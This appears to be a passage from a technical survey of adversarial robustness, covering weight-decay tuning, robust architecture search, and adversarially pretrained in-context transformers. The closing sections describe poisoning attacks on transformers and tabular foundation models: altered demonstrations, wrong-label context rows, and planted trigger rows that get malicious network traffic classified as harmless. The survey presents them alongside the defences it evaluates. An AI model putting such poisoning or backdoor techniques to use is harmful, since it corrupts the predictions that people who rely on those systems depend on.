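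Weight decay has a particularly large effect. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared networks trained with weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. All three settings gave similar clean accuracy, but 5 × 10⁻⁴ gave the best robustness, even when the learning rate for the two weaker settings was lowered early, just before overfitting began. Tuning for clean accuracy alone would therefore have given little reason to choose 5 × 10⁻⁴.

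The best value also depends on the threat model. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) considers transfer attacks and query-based attacks. In a query-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's responses to chosen inputs. These are some results from the paper's weight-decay sweep for a single model.

| Weight decay | Clean | Transfer attack | Query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 87% | 41% | 26% |
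| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 89% | 18% | 23% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 94% | 1% | 34% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| 1 × 10⁻² | 79% | 11% | 16% |

The best setting against transfer attacks is one-twentieth of the best setting against query attacks. The transfer results drop from 41% to 18% between neighbouring values, which suggests that they are noisy, but the overall trend is clear.

The learning-rate schedule matters mostly because of robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that most of this overfitting occurs shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. Tuning the starting rate or the timing of the drop did not help. Tuning the rate after the drop improved the best checkpoint's robust performance by only 0.5%, and the network still overfitted.

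Early stopping avoids most of this loss by keeping the checkpoint with the best robust validation accuracy. According to Zhou and colleagues, that paper found it the most effective of the standard techniques it compared, ahead of the data-augmentation methods cutout and mixup, and later work confirmed this. Attacking 1,000 validation images after each epoch adds only about 2% to the computation needed to attack 50,000 training images.

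Tuning can probably achieve much of the gain reported for more elaborate methods. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) adjusted weight decay at every step according to the size of the classification gradient relative to the weights. This hand-written rule improved robustness over the best fixed value by a relative 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, results comparable to those of the leading methods of the time. For a network with 48% robust accuracy, a relative gain of 10% would be almost 5 percentage points, more than the 3.4 that BiLAW added to adversarial training.

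Differences between baselines are just as large. Ordinary adversarial training of a wide residual network scored 48.0% under AutoAttack in Holtz and colleagues' experiments and 44.0% in Mądry and colleagues' original version. The networks and training details differ, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. But a gain of three or four points over adversarial training is weak evidence for a meta-learned method unless the baseline had equally careful tuning and early stopping.

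## Searching for architectures under attack

The outer loop can also choose the network's architecture, with φ specifying which operations the network contains and how they connect. Neural architecture search automates this choice, and its robust versions rank candidates by how well they withstand attacks. With the same training and data, searched networks are about 2 to 3 points more robust than hand-designed ones of similar size, but changing the training recipe can make as large a difference. In the largest benchmark, a search that scores candidates on clean accuracy finds networks almost as robust as those found by a search that scores them under attack.

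### How a robust search works

Most researchers in this area search for a cell, a small group of layers that they stack many times to form the full network. A cell consists of nodes joined by edges. The search picks an operation for each edge, such as a 3 × 3 convolution, pooling, a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, or nothing.

Adversarially training every candidate separately would take too long, so most methods train a single supernet, a large network that contains all the candidates. The search evaluates a candidate by switching off the operations it lacks and keeping the shared weights. These evaluations rank the candidates only roughly, so researchers usually retrain the chosen architecture from scratch.

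Differentiable search also makes φ continuous, so that the outer loop can use gradients. In DARTS, the best-known method of this kind, each edge computes every possible operation *o* and mixes the results:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\phi_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\phi_{o'}}}\; o(x)$$

If an edge has three operations with φ values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares of the mixture are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The search alternates between updating the weights on training data and updating φ on validation data. At the end it keeps only the operation with the largest φ. Here, that discards a third of the mixture, so the final network may behave differently from the supernet evaluated during the search.

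Robust search methods differ mainly in the score they use to rate architectures. *HERCULES* (2026) describes several alternatives to measuring accuracy under attack. RNAS compares a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, RACL limits how fast the output can change with the input, and REASON uses CLEVER, a robustness estimate that does not depend on any particular attack. In *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness*, Cheng, Li and colleagues object that researchers usually optimise for one small perturbation limit, which may leave a network weak against larger perturbations, so their search covers a wide range of limits.

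Evolutionary search can score candidate architectures directly on robust accuracy. Dong and colleagues' survey describes MORAS, which balances clean accuracy against robustness to several attacks, and a later method that saves time by evaluating candidates at two levels of precision. More recently, *NERO-Net* (2026) evolves robust convolutional networks.

### RobNet step by step

In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) used a supernet to find a family of networks called RobNet. Each cell has 14 edges, and each edge can contain a convolution, a skip connection, both or neither. That allows 4¹⁴, or about 270 million, different cells, each described in φ by 28 zeros and ones.

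For each training batch, the procedure randomly switches off some entries of φ, attacks the resulting sub-network with 7-step PGD, and updates the shared weights on the attacked images. Guo and colleagues then sampled 1,000 sub-networks and adversarially trained each for three more epochs, which greatly improved their robustness. Finally, they ranked the sub-networks by accuracy under PGD on validation images. The average accuracy was 50.3%, but many sub-networks scored far lower.

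To find out what the best sub-networks had in common, they trained a linear classifier to separate the top 300 from the bottom 300 using only φ. It classified 98.7% of them correctly, and almost all its weights were positive, so nearly every added connection was associated with higher robustness. Extra convolutions also add parameters, so the higher robustness could come from denser wiring or from larger networks. When they restricted the number of convolutions, convolutions between neighbouring nodes improved robustness more than ones that skipped over nodes, except in the largest networks.

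They also let each cell have its own design. Because this makes the search space vastly larger, they first rejected candidates in which an attack greatly changed the relationship between a cell's input and output features. In a sample of 50 networks, larger changes in the deeper cells correlated with a wider gap between clean and robust accuracy.

The outer loop in RobNet is therefore mostly random sampling, and researchers draw design rules from the results. Guo and colleagues say they selected representative networks, not the best ones. They trained these and several hand-designed networks on CIFAR-10 with the same 7-step PGD procedure. The table lists two pairs of similarly sized networks, then RobNet-free, whose cells vary.

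| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.95 million | 82.7% | 47.5% |
| RobNet-large | 6.89 million | 78.6% | 49.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 86.4% | 46.9% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.4 million | 85.7% | 50.3% |
| RobNet-free | 5.5 million | 82.8% | 52.6% |

RobNet-large gains 1.8 points of robust accuracy over DenseNet-121 but loses about 4 points on clean images. In the larger pair, the searched network gains 3.4 points of robust accuracy and loses only 0.7 on clean images. RobNet-free beats DenseNet-121 by 5.1 points of robust accuracy, with fewer parameters and about the same clean accuracy.

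That last gap mostly disappeared when other researchers trained the two networks. In *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021), which also used 7-step PGD training, RobNet-free led DenseNet-121 by only 1.2 points under 100-step PGD and 1.1 under AutoAttack. DenseNet-121 gained 2.5 points from the new training recipe, while RobNet-free lost 1.4. Using the same recipe for every network makes a comparison fairer, but the recipe may still suit one architecture better than another.

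### Searching for a smooth loss

Mok and colleagues' own method, AdvRush, adds a penalty to DARTS instead of running PGD. It favours architectures whose loss has little curvature around clean images, because a sharply curved loss can rise quickly under a small perturbation. The supernet trains on clean data, and the outer loop minimises

$$L(\theta^*, \phi;\, D_{\text{val}}) + \gamma \,\big\| \nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x) \big\|$$

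where θ* is the supernet's trained weights, *D*_val is the validation data, and *z* is a direction of length one given by the sign of the input gradient, as in FGSM. The penalty measures how much the gradient changes after a move of length *h* in that direction. It needs only a second input gradient, which takes much less computation than a multi-step attack. The search runs for 50 epochs without the penalty and then 10 epochs with it.

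The table shows CIFAR-10 results after identical adversarial training. PDARTS is a variant of DARTS that searches only for clean accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 84.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 86.0% | 50.5% | 47.5% |
| PDARTS | 3.4 million | 85.4% | 51.3% | 48.5% |
| RobNet-free | 5.6 million | 85.0% | 52.1% | 48.6% |
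| AdvRush | 4.2 million | 87.3% | 53.1% | 50.0% |

AdvRush beats DenseNet-121 by 2.6 points under AutoAttack with 40% fewer parameters, so its advantage cannot come from size. But PDARTS also beats DenseNet-121, and nearly matches RobNet-free, without any robust objective. The smoothness penalty may therefore account for only AdvRush's 1.5-point lead over PDARTS, and part of that lead could come from AdvRush having more parameters. The reported setting of γ is also the best of five, and at the other four the lead is between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

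Mok and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of attacking the images used to update φ. After adversarial training, the resulting architectures reached 46% to 49% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 53.1% for AdvRush. They suspect that alternating between fitting clean and attacked data disrupts the search.

Another possible reason is that a supernet trained on clean images has almost no robustness, so its loss under attack is a poor predictor of how an architecture would perform after adversarial training. That loss may favour operations that change the image very little. In two of the six architectures found this way, 12 of the 16 operations were pooling or skip connections, which have no weights, compared with 6 of 16 for AdvRush. All six had only 2.1 to 3.0 million parameters, so their small size may explain part of their weakness.

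An architecture cannot replace adversarial training, although *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that complex wiring can make a network robust without it. AdvRush has 55.9% accuracy under FGSM after ordinary training, but Mok and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of such networks falls almost to zero under PGD.

### Benchmarks of a whole search space

To measure how much architecture matters beyond a few selected networks, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a standard search space. Its cells have six edges with five possible operations each, which gives 15,625 combinations but only 6,466 different networks. Wu and colleagues trained each one against 7-step PGD at 8/255, with three random seeds on each of three data sets, which took about 107,000 GPU-hours. *HERCULES* describes the result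 as a common framework for evaluating future work.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM ranged from about 40% to 70%. These figures must be for the smaller of the two limits tested, 3/255, because the best network scored 53.7% under FGSM at 8/255. At the same limit, that network scored 48.2% under 20-step PGD.

All the networks were trained on the same data with the same recipe, but they had different numbers of parameters. A 3 × 3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1 × 1 convolution with the same channels, and the other three options have none. The ten most robust networks used 3 × 3 convolutions on most edges, so much of the range in robustness probably reflects size. Removing two connections lowered the best score under PGD only slightly, from 48.3% to 47.1%, but removing four lowered it to 31.9%.

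An earlier benchmark helps separate the effects of architecture and adversarial training. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked networks from the same search space after ordinary training. The best network's robust accuracy, averaged over FGSM and PGD at both limits, was about 30%, compared with about 60% for the best adversarially trained network in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

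The two benchmarks also show that an architecture's clean accuracy after ordinary training is a good predictor of its accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. The rank correlation between the two is 0.97, where 1 means that they rank the architectures identically. Accuracy under PGD after ordinary training is a much worse predictor, with a rank correlation of only 0.38. A researcher who plans to use adversarial training can therefore save compute by ruling out most weak architectures without running an attack.

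This high correlation was calculated over the whole search space, including many poor networks, and Wu and colleagues found more disagreement near the top of the rankings. Even there, adding an attack to the score helped only slightly. They compared several search methods by looking up results in the benchmark. The first three searches in the table could each check 150 networks.

| Search method and score | Clean | 20-step PGD at 8/255 |
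|---|---|---|
| Local search, accuracy under PGD | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Local search, clean accuracy | 79.6% | 47.8% |
| Random search, accuracy under PGD | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| KNAS, no training | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| NASI, no training | 66.6% | 37.9% |
| AdvRush | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | 33.2% | 21.3% |

The clean accuracy here is measured after adversarial training. Scoring architectures under PGD instead improved local search by only 0.3 points, and two other search methods by 0.1 and 0.2. When the inner loop already uses adversarial training, the outer loop only has to find an architecture that trains well. Adversarial querying needs the attack in the outer loop because its inner loop trains on clean images.

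AdvRush does much worse here than in its original experiments. It scores 14 points below random search, and DARTS, on which it is based, is another 12 points lower. One likely reason is that DARTS tends to favour skip connections, which can leave the final network with too few weights. AdvRush's earlier success therefore depended partly on its original search space, where DARTS already found good networks.

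KNAS ranks candidates with the neural tangent kernel, the similarity measure that Tsilivis and colleagues used to optimise training data. For very wide networks with *D* layers and *N* training examples, Wu and colleagues proved that, apart from smaller terms and constants, the error under attack is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2\; y^\top \tilde{K}^{-1} y}{N}}$$

where *y* contains the training labels and *K̃* is a matrix of similarities between images that an attacker has perturbed once or twice. This suggests that computing the kernel on attacked images could help predict robustness before training. In their tests, kernels from attacked images did predict robust accuracy better than kernels from clean ones. Yet KNAS, which used PGD images in this comparison, only matched random search. Its advantage is speed, because checking 150 networks without the benchmark would take about 276 GPU-hours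 of adversarial training.

### Hand-designed architectures

A good search result also has to beat carefully hand-designed networks, which researchers have improved considerably. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks, whose skip connections let each block add a correction to its input. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 as they added their main changes to the block one at a time. CW is a 40-step version of the attack.

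| Block design | Parameters | Clean | 20-step PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic block | 267 million | 85.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% |
| Bottleneck block | 265 million | 85.5% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| With parallel convolutions | 265 million | 85.5% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| With chained convolutions | 262 million | 86.3% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| With modified channel weighting | 270 million | 86.6% | 60.5% | 57.8% |

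A bottleneck block temporarily reduces the number of channels. The next two changes split the block's convolution into smaller ones. The final change, channel weighting, multiplies each channel by a factor computed from the image. Its standard form reduced robustness, but adding a skip connection around it fixed this.

This is the best-controlled comparison of architectures here, because the networks have almost the same number of parameters, need about the same computation, and were trained in the same way on the same data. Huang and colleagues also repeated their experiments with different random seeds. The new block gained 3.7 points under PGD and 3.3 under CW. The PGD gain is larger than the gains of RobNet-large and AdvRush over DenseNet-121, but smaller than the 5.1 points that Guo and colleagues measured for RobNet-free. On CIFAR-100, the new block gained 4.1 points under PGD and 2.7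 under CW.

Researchers usually make networks wider to improve robustness, but Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks were more robust for the same amount of computation, and that the best ratio of depth to width was 7 to 3. Scaling wide residual networks by this ratio added about 2 points of robust accuracy with roughly half the parameters. Mok and colleagues, however, found no clear relationship between robustness and either depth or width, although they compared only 12 networks. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that reducing capacity in the last stage of the network improved robustness.

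Smooth activation functions are a less reliable improvement. The standard ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and several earlier studies reported better robustness after replacing it with a smooth curve. Huang and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the data set and training settings. Smooth functions worked well only without weight decay on the scaling and shifting parameters of batch normalisation. Huang and colleagues kept ReLU in their final design.

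Their best network had 61.1% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data and 63.7% with 500,000 additional images. The extra data added 2.6 points, about as much as many changes in architecture do. Both figures probably also benefit from a stronger training recipe, with 400 epochs and weight averaging, so they are not directly comparable to the results for RobNet or AdvRush.

Feature denoising blocks are designed to remove the effects of an attack inside the network. Each block applies a classical denoising operation to the features, followed by a learned 1 × 1 convolution. Very large networks with these blocks once had the best robustness on ImageNet against attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. The blocks help much less in other settings. Guo and colleagues found that they raised accuracy under 100-step PGD by only 0.7 percentage points for both ResNet-18 and RobNet-large, but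 also raised RobNet-large's clean accuracy from 78.6% to 84.0%.

In small few-shot networks, the blocks did not help. Goldblum and colleagues added them at different points in an R2-D2 network trained with adversarial querying. The best position, after the fourth layer, gave 57.7% clean and 31.1% robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, compared with 57.9% and 31.5% without a block. An architectural feature that helps a large classifier may therefore not help a small meta-learned one.

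### Size, training and vision transformers

A fair comparison of searched networks often requires changing their size. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adjusts the number of cells and channels in AdvRush and RACL to match the complexity of the other networks. This keeps the cell design but changes the depth and width, which may themselves affect robustness.

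Training settings are harder to control for. Both Mok and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, a fifth of the value that worked best in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Better-tuned settings could change the ranking of architectures, especially when they differ by only a point or two.

All these comparisons involve convolutional networks. In their benchmark and proofs, Wu and colleagues do not cover vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them. They call this a major limitation and explain that transformers are harder to analyse because their architecture is more complicated and their training procedures are different. Results from the vision-language models used for few-shot prompt learning cannot isolate the effect of the architecture, because they also depend on very large pretraining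 data sets. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to train transformers and convolutional networks of similar size on the same data, tuning adversarial training separately for each.

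## Transformers that learn robustly from examples in the prompt

A transformer can also be the whole learning algorithm. During in-context learning, it receives a task's labelled examples, called demonstrations, followed by an unlabelled query, and predicts the query's label in one forward pass. Its weights, the meta-parameters φ, do not change. The demonstrations are the support data, and pretraining on many such tasks is the outer loop.

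Adversarial pretraining keeps the demonstrations clean and attacks the query, as adversarial querying does in few-shot learning. Because the inner loop takes no gradient steps, ordinary backpropagation through the layers gives the outer gradient exactly, with no product of Hessians to approximate. If the method works, a developer does the adversarial training once, and users get a robust classifier for each new task just by supplying clean examples.

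Kumano (2026) proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that adversarial training works for one family of tasks.

### Gaussian tasks and a linear transformer

In each task, the inputs form two clouds, one per label, on opposite sides of the origin:

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

The label *y* is +1 or −1, and *U* is a random rotation that differs from task to task. The mean μ and the covariance Σ are the same in every task, so the transformer needs the demonstrations only to infer the rotation.

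The transformer uses linear attention, a common simplification in theoretical work that leaves out the softmax function of standard attention. Pretraining uses *T* tasks, each with *N* clean demonstrations *S*_*t* and one query, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L\big(f_\phi(x_t + \delta;\, S_t),\, y_t\big)$$

This is the robust meta-loss with one query per task, except that the attacker's limit ρ applies to the L2 norm of the change. The demonstrations cannot attend to the query, so the model's output is *w·x*, where the weights *w* depend only on φ and the demonstrations. The worst attack therefore moves the query by ρ directly against *w*, which lowers the margin by ρ‖*w*‖. Because this attack is known exactly, neither training nor testing needs PGD, and gradient masking cannot inflate the results.

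### A worked example with two features

Take a mean of (1, 0.1), variances of 1 and 0.01, and an attack radius of about 0.186. Ignore the rotation, which turns everything together. The error rate of a linear classifier with weights *w* is

$$F\left(-\,\frac{\mu \cdot w - \rho\,\|w\|}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where *F*(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Setting ρ to zero gives the clean error.

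Without an attack, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 10). Each feature's mean equals its standard deviation, so the two features are equally informative, and the second needs ten times the weight only because its values are ten times smaller. But the attacker can shift the second feature by nearly twice its mean. These weights have an average margin of 2 and a length of 10.05, so the attack reduces the margin by 1.87.

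Kumano uses a known formula for the best weights under attack:

$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau\,\big\|(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu\big\| = \rho$$

Adding τ to every variance has little effect on a feature that varies a lot and a large effect on one that hardly varies. Here τ is 0.19, so the variances become 1.19 and 0.20. Dividing the means by these variances gives weights of 1/1.19 = 0.84 and 0.1/0.20 = 0.50. The weight vector has length 0.978, and 0.19 × 0.978 = 0.186, which satisfies the second equation.

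| Weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10), best without an attack | 7.9% | 46.3% |
| (0.84, 0.50), best under attack | 14.5% | 20.0% |
| (1, 0.1), the mean itself | 15.6% | 20.5% |

The last row shows what a single layer can produce. In a simple version of the transformer, every demonstration has a slot that holds its label, and the query has an empty slot for the prediction. A layer multiplies each demonstration's input by the number in its slot and averages the results. It then takes the dot product of that average with every input and adds a learned multiple of each dot product to that input's slot. In the first layer the average is μ, so the prediction after one layer can only be the dot product of the query with a multiple of μ.

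The first layer also changes the demonstrations' slots. When the second layer averages again, the new slot values bring in the covariance, and the average now includes Σμ, which is (1, 0.001). The robust weights are a mixture of the two vectors:

$$(0.84,\ 0.50) \approx 5.04\,\mu - 4.20\,\Sigma\mu$$

Two layers can produce this mixture. With learned multiples of 1 in the first layer and −0.31 in the second, the final weights are (0.062, 0.037). These point in the same direction as (0.84, 0.50), so both sets of weights classify every input the same way. One layer cannot reach that direction, although in this example it loses only half a percentage point under attack.

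### What the theorems guarantee

With more features, the robust weights may need further terms, such as Σ²μ, and each extra layer adds one. Using *r* layers guarantees the optimum. For independent features, *r* is the number of distinct variances among features with a nonzero mean, which is two in the example.

Kumano measures excess robust error, the gap between the transformer's error under attack and the lowest error any classifier could have, even one that knew the task's distribution. If the transformer has at least *r* layers and the attack is too small to cancel the mean, there is a fixed set of weights for which this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/*N* on every task in the family, where *N* is the number of demonstrations.

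A second theorem covers weights that come from training. If adversarial pretraining finds the minimum of its loss, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

so more demonstrations cannot fully make up for too few pretraining tasks. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified and does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimum. A separate proof covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but only for two layers, *r* of at most two, and a single trainable matrix.

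Even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, standard pretraining leaves a fixed excess error under attack whenever *r* is at least two, because it learns the best weights for clean queries. In the example, the excess is 26 points. If *r* is one, the clean and robust weights point the same way, and standard pretraining is enough.

Robustness can reduce clean accuracy in this setting even with unlimited data. In the example, the clean error rises from 7.9% to 14.5%. Robust prediction also needs more demonstrations. In one construction with *d* features, a single demonstration brings a standard predictor within a fixed distance of its optimum, while a robust predictor needs a number proportional to √*d*.

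Simulations with 100 features agree with the theorems. The table gives accuracy for ten-layer linear transformers that Kumano pretrained on 1,000 tasks.

| Demonstrations | Standard: clean | Standard: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 500 | 98.7% | 39.6% | 94.1% | 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

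Extra demonstrations tend to make the standard model less robust, probably because they let it find the low-variance features that an attacker can easily reverse. Its robust accuracy also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 21 points. In a larger experiment, ten layers essentially reached the optimum. Two layers came close even though *r* was ten, so the depth condition is sufficient but not necessary.

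The assumption that every task shares μ and Σ is important because the learned multiples depend on both. Suppose a new task has the example's mean, but its first feature has a variance of 2 instead of 1. Multiples of 1 and −0.31 then give weights of about (−0.25, 0.04), with the wrong sign on the main feature, and the model misclassifies 76% of clean inputs. A transformer trained on tasks with different variances might learn to adjust, but the theorems do not cover that case, and Kumano lists it as future work.

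### The earlier single-layer result

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) had already analysed a transformer with one linear layer in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*. Their pretraining tasks resemble the earlier example with 51 features. In each task, one feature equals the label and the others are weakly correlated with it. The feature that equals the label changes from task to task. The attacker's perturbations are bounded in the L-infinity norm.

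The transformer's best weights can be derived exactly. After standard pretraining, the transformer gives every feature of the query the same weight, whatever the demonstrations contain. When the pretraining loss includes a moderate attack, the transformer gives more weight to features that are larger and more consistent in the demonstrations. A strong feature therefore affects the prediction through both its size and its weight. With strong features of size 160/255 and weak ones of 8/255, the standard model becomes vulnerable at roughly 20 weak features per strong one, and the adversarially pretrained model at roughly 400.

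Under a stronger attack, the best weights are all zero and the transformer learns nothing. The same thing happened in the 51-feature example when all features had to share one step size. The attack limit that guarantees this failure falls as the number of features grows. If the weak features have a size of at most 0.1, the limit is about 0.94 for 20 features and 0.08 for 10,000. A classifier that picked out the largest feature would withstand any limit up to 0.5, so with 10,000 features the single layer causes the failure.

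On real images, the single-layer model had limited success. Kumano and colleagues tested it on pairs of classes, with perturbations limited to 0.1. Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy on MNIST from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 21% to 34%, which is still below the 50% that a model would score on a two-class task by always giving the same answer.

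The later paper allows features of any strength, clouds turned in any direction, and many layers. It also bounds the error rate, while the earlier theorems bound only the average margin under attack, which can be positive even when the model gets many inputs wrong.

### Softmax transformers on images

Kumano also pretrained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on two-class image tasks. Each prompt contained 50 demonstrations per class, and the test classes did not appear in pretraining. During training, Kumano attacked the query with 10-step PGD.

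| Data | Standard: clean / robust | Adversarial: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4 / 27.6 | 67.0 / 52.8 |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0 / 23.8 | 74.6 / 62.4 |

Robustness carries over to new classes, but not much of it is useful. On Tiny ImageNet, the robust model is only 2.8 points better than always giving the same answer, and it loses 10 points of clean accuracy. The result on Caltech-256 is better, with a gain of 38.6 points under attack and a loss of 3.4 points on clean images.

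The transformers received each image as 512 numbers, computed from its pixels by principal component analysis, and the attacker changed those numbers by up to 2.26 in L2 norm. On a 64-by-64 colour image, a change of that size spread evenly would be about 5/255 per value. This compression never enlarges a change, so the robust accuracies should also hold against pixel changes with the same L2 norm. The final tests used two of AutoAttack's four components, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and FAB. The other two do not apply here, because the logit-ratio loss needs a model with more than one output and Square Attack needs the spatial layout of an image. Both attacks used in the tests follow gradients, so gradient masking is harder to rule out here than for the linear models.

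These transformers are also tiny by current standards, and Kumano acknowledges that the value of robust pretraining at the scale of modern foundation models is unknown.

### Attacks on the demonstrations

All these results assume that nobody has tampered with the demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who alters some demonstrations to force a particular output. The tasks were linear regressions with 20 features and 40 demonstrations.

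A single-layer linear transformer pretrained on such tasks learns to take one step of gradient descent. Apart from some rescaling, its prediction for a query *x*_*q* from *M* demonstrations is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

An attacker can produce any output by altering one demonstration. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the prediction by 8 and picks a demonstration whose dot product with the query is 4. With 40 demonstrations, its label has to rise by 40 × 8/4 = 80. Labels in these tasks usually lie within about 10 of zero, so a person would notice the change, but the transformer cannot discard outliers. The attacker can also change the input instead of the label. Unlike the attacks on queries, these attacks on demonstrations have no size limit.

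Anwar and colleagues then used gradient-based attacks on eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. Changing the input of one demonstration was usually enough to bring the output close to the target, but attacks that changed only labels generally had to alter several. Adding layers did not consistently improve robustness. Longer prompts improved it when the number of altered demonstrations was fixed, but not when the proportion was fixed.

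Adversarial training was much more effective. At each update, a five-step attack altered one or three demonstrations, and the model learned to predict the correct value anyway. Models trained against three altered demonstrations became considerably more robust to seven. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to an ordinary model worked about as well as 500,000 steps from scratch. Clean accuracy fell very slightly with training against altered inputs and moderately with training against altered labels. The main tests used the same kind of gradient attack as the training, so a different attack method might still find weaknesses. Attacks transferred from other models would be a weak check for this, because attacks often failed to transfer even between large transformers that differed only in their random starting weights.

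The same approach extends to learning from rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer alongside a population of attackers that falsify the rewards in its context. The transformer significantly outperformed standard bandit algorithms (methods for choosing among options with unknown payoffs), including some designed to handle corrupted rewards.

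Training against altered demonstrations and training against altered queries protect different parts of the prompt. A model trained with Kumano's procedure still computes its weights from averages over the demonstrations, so a single sufficiently extreme demonstration can push those weights in almost any direction.

### Tabular foundation models

The most practical in-context classifiers of this kind work on tables. TabPFN and TabICL, two tabular foundation models, are transformers pretrained on a very large number of synthetic tables. A user supplies labelled rows from a real table as context, and the model predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

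The context is easy to attack if it comes straight from a live database. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, replaced one context row with a copy of the target row that carried the wrong label. Across 30 data sets with up to 2,400 context rows, this row reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three such rows reversed nearly all of them, and accuracy on other rows hardly changed. Copies with the correct label had almost no effect, so the wrong label caused the damage.

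Tree-based methods are vulnerable to this too. A random forest trained on the same poisoned rows almost always gave the wrong answer, and CatBoost did so about as often as the transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also compared TabPFN with the tree-based XGBoost on 49 data sets. Under one poisoning attack, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.8% for TabPFN and from 82.8% to 78.2% for XGBoost. However, poisoned rows affect a tabular foundation model immediately, whereas they affect a tree-based model only after it is retrained.

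An attacker can also plant a trigger in the context. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) added an artificial pattern to 10 of 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows as harmless network traffic. When malicious rows carried the same pattern, the two models classified 96% to 100% of them as harmless. Accuracy did not systematically fall when the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context and favoured those close to the other class.

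*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tests two defences against attacks on the query, using real data about credit applications, phishing links and hospital patients. The first, adversarial fine-tuning, updates the transformer's weights on attacked query rows and leaves the context clean. This is the closest of these experiments to Kumano's objective. The second keeps the weights fixed and replaces context rows with attacked copies that have the correct labels, so the context itself becomes φ. The attack, CAA, combines gradient steps with an evolutionary search and satisfies each data set's constraints. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, both measured only on rows of the positive class.

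| Model and defence | Credit | Phishing | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, none | 59.7 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 30.8 |
| TabPFNv2, fine-tuned weights | 62.7 / 12.0 | 97.2 / 31.2 | 73.3 / 31.1 |
| TabPFNv2, attacked context | 60.4 / 41.2 | 96.2 / 69.4 | 70.7 / 51.5 |
| TabICL, none | 59.6 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 30.5 |
| TabICL, fine-tuned weights | 54.4 / 20.4 | 96.6 / 22.6 | 71.6 / 32.2 |
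| TabICL, attacked context | 60.3 / 39.6 | 97.3 / 75.6 | 76.2 / 54.7 |
| Best conventional network | 74.5 / 69.9 | 94.3 / 89.8 | 78.0 / 66.6 |

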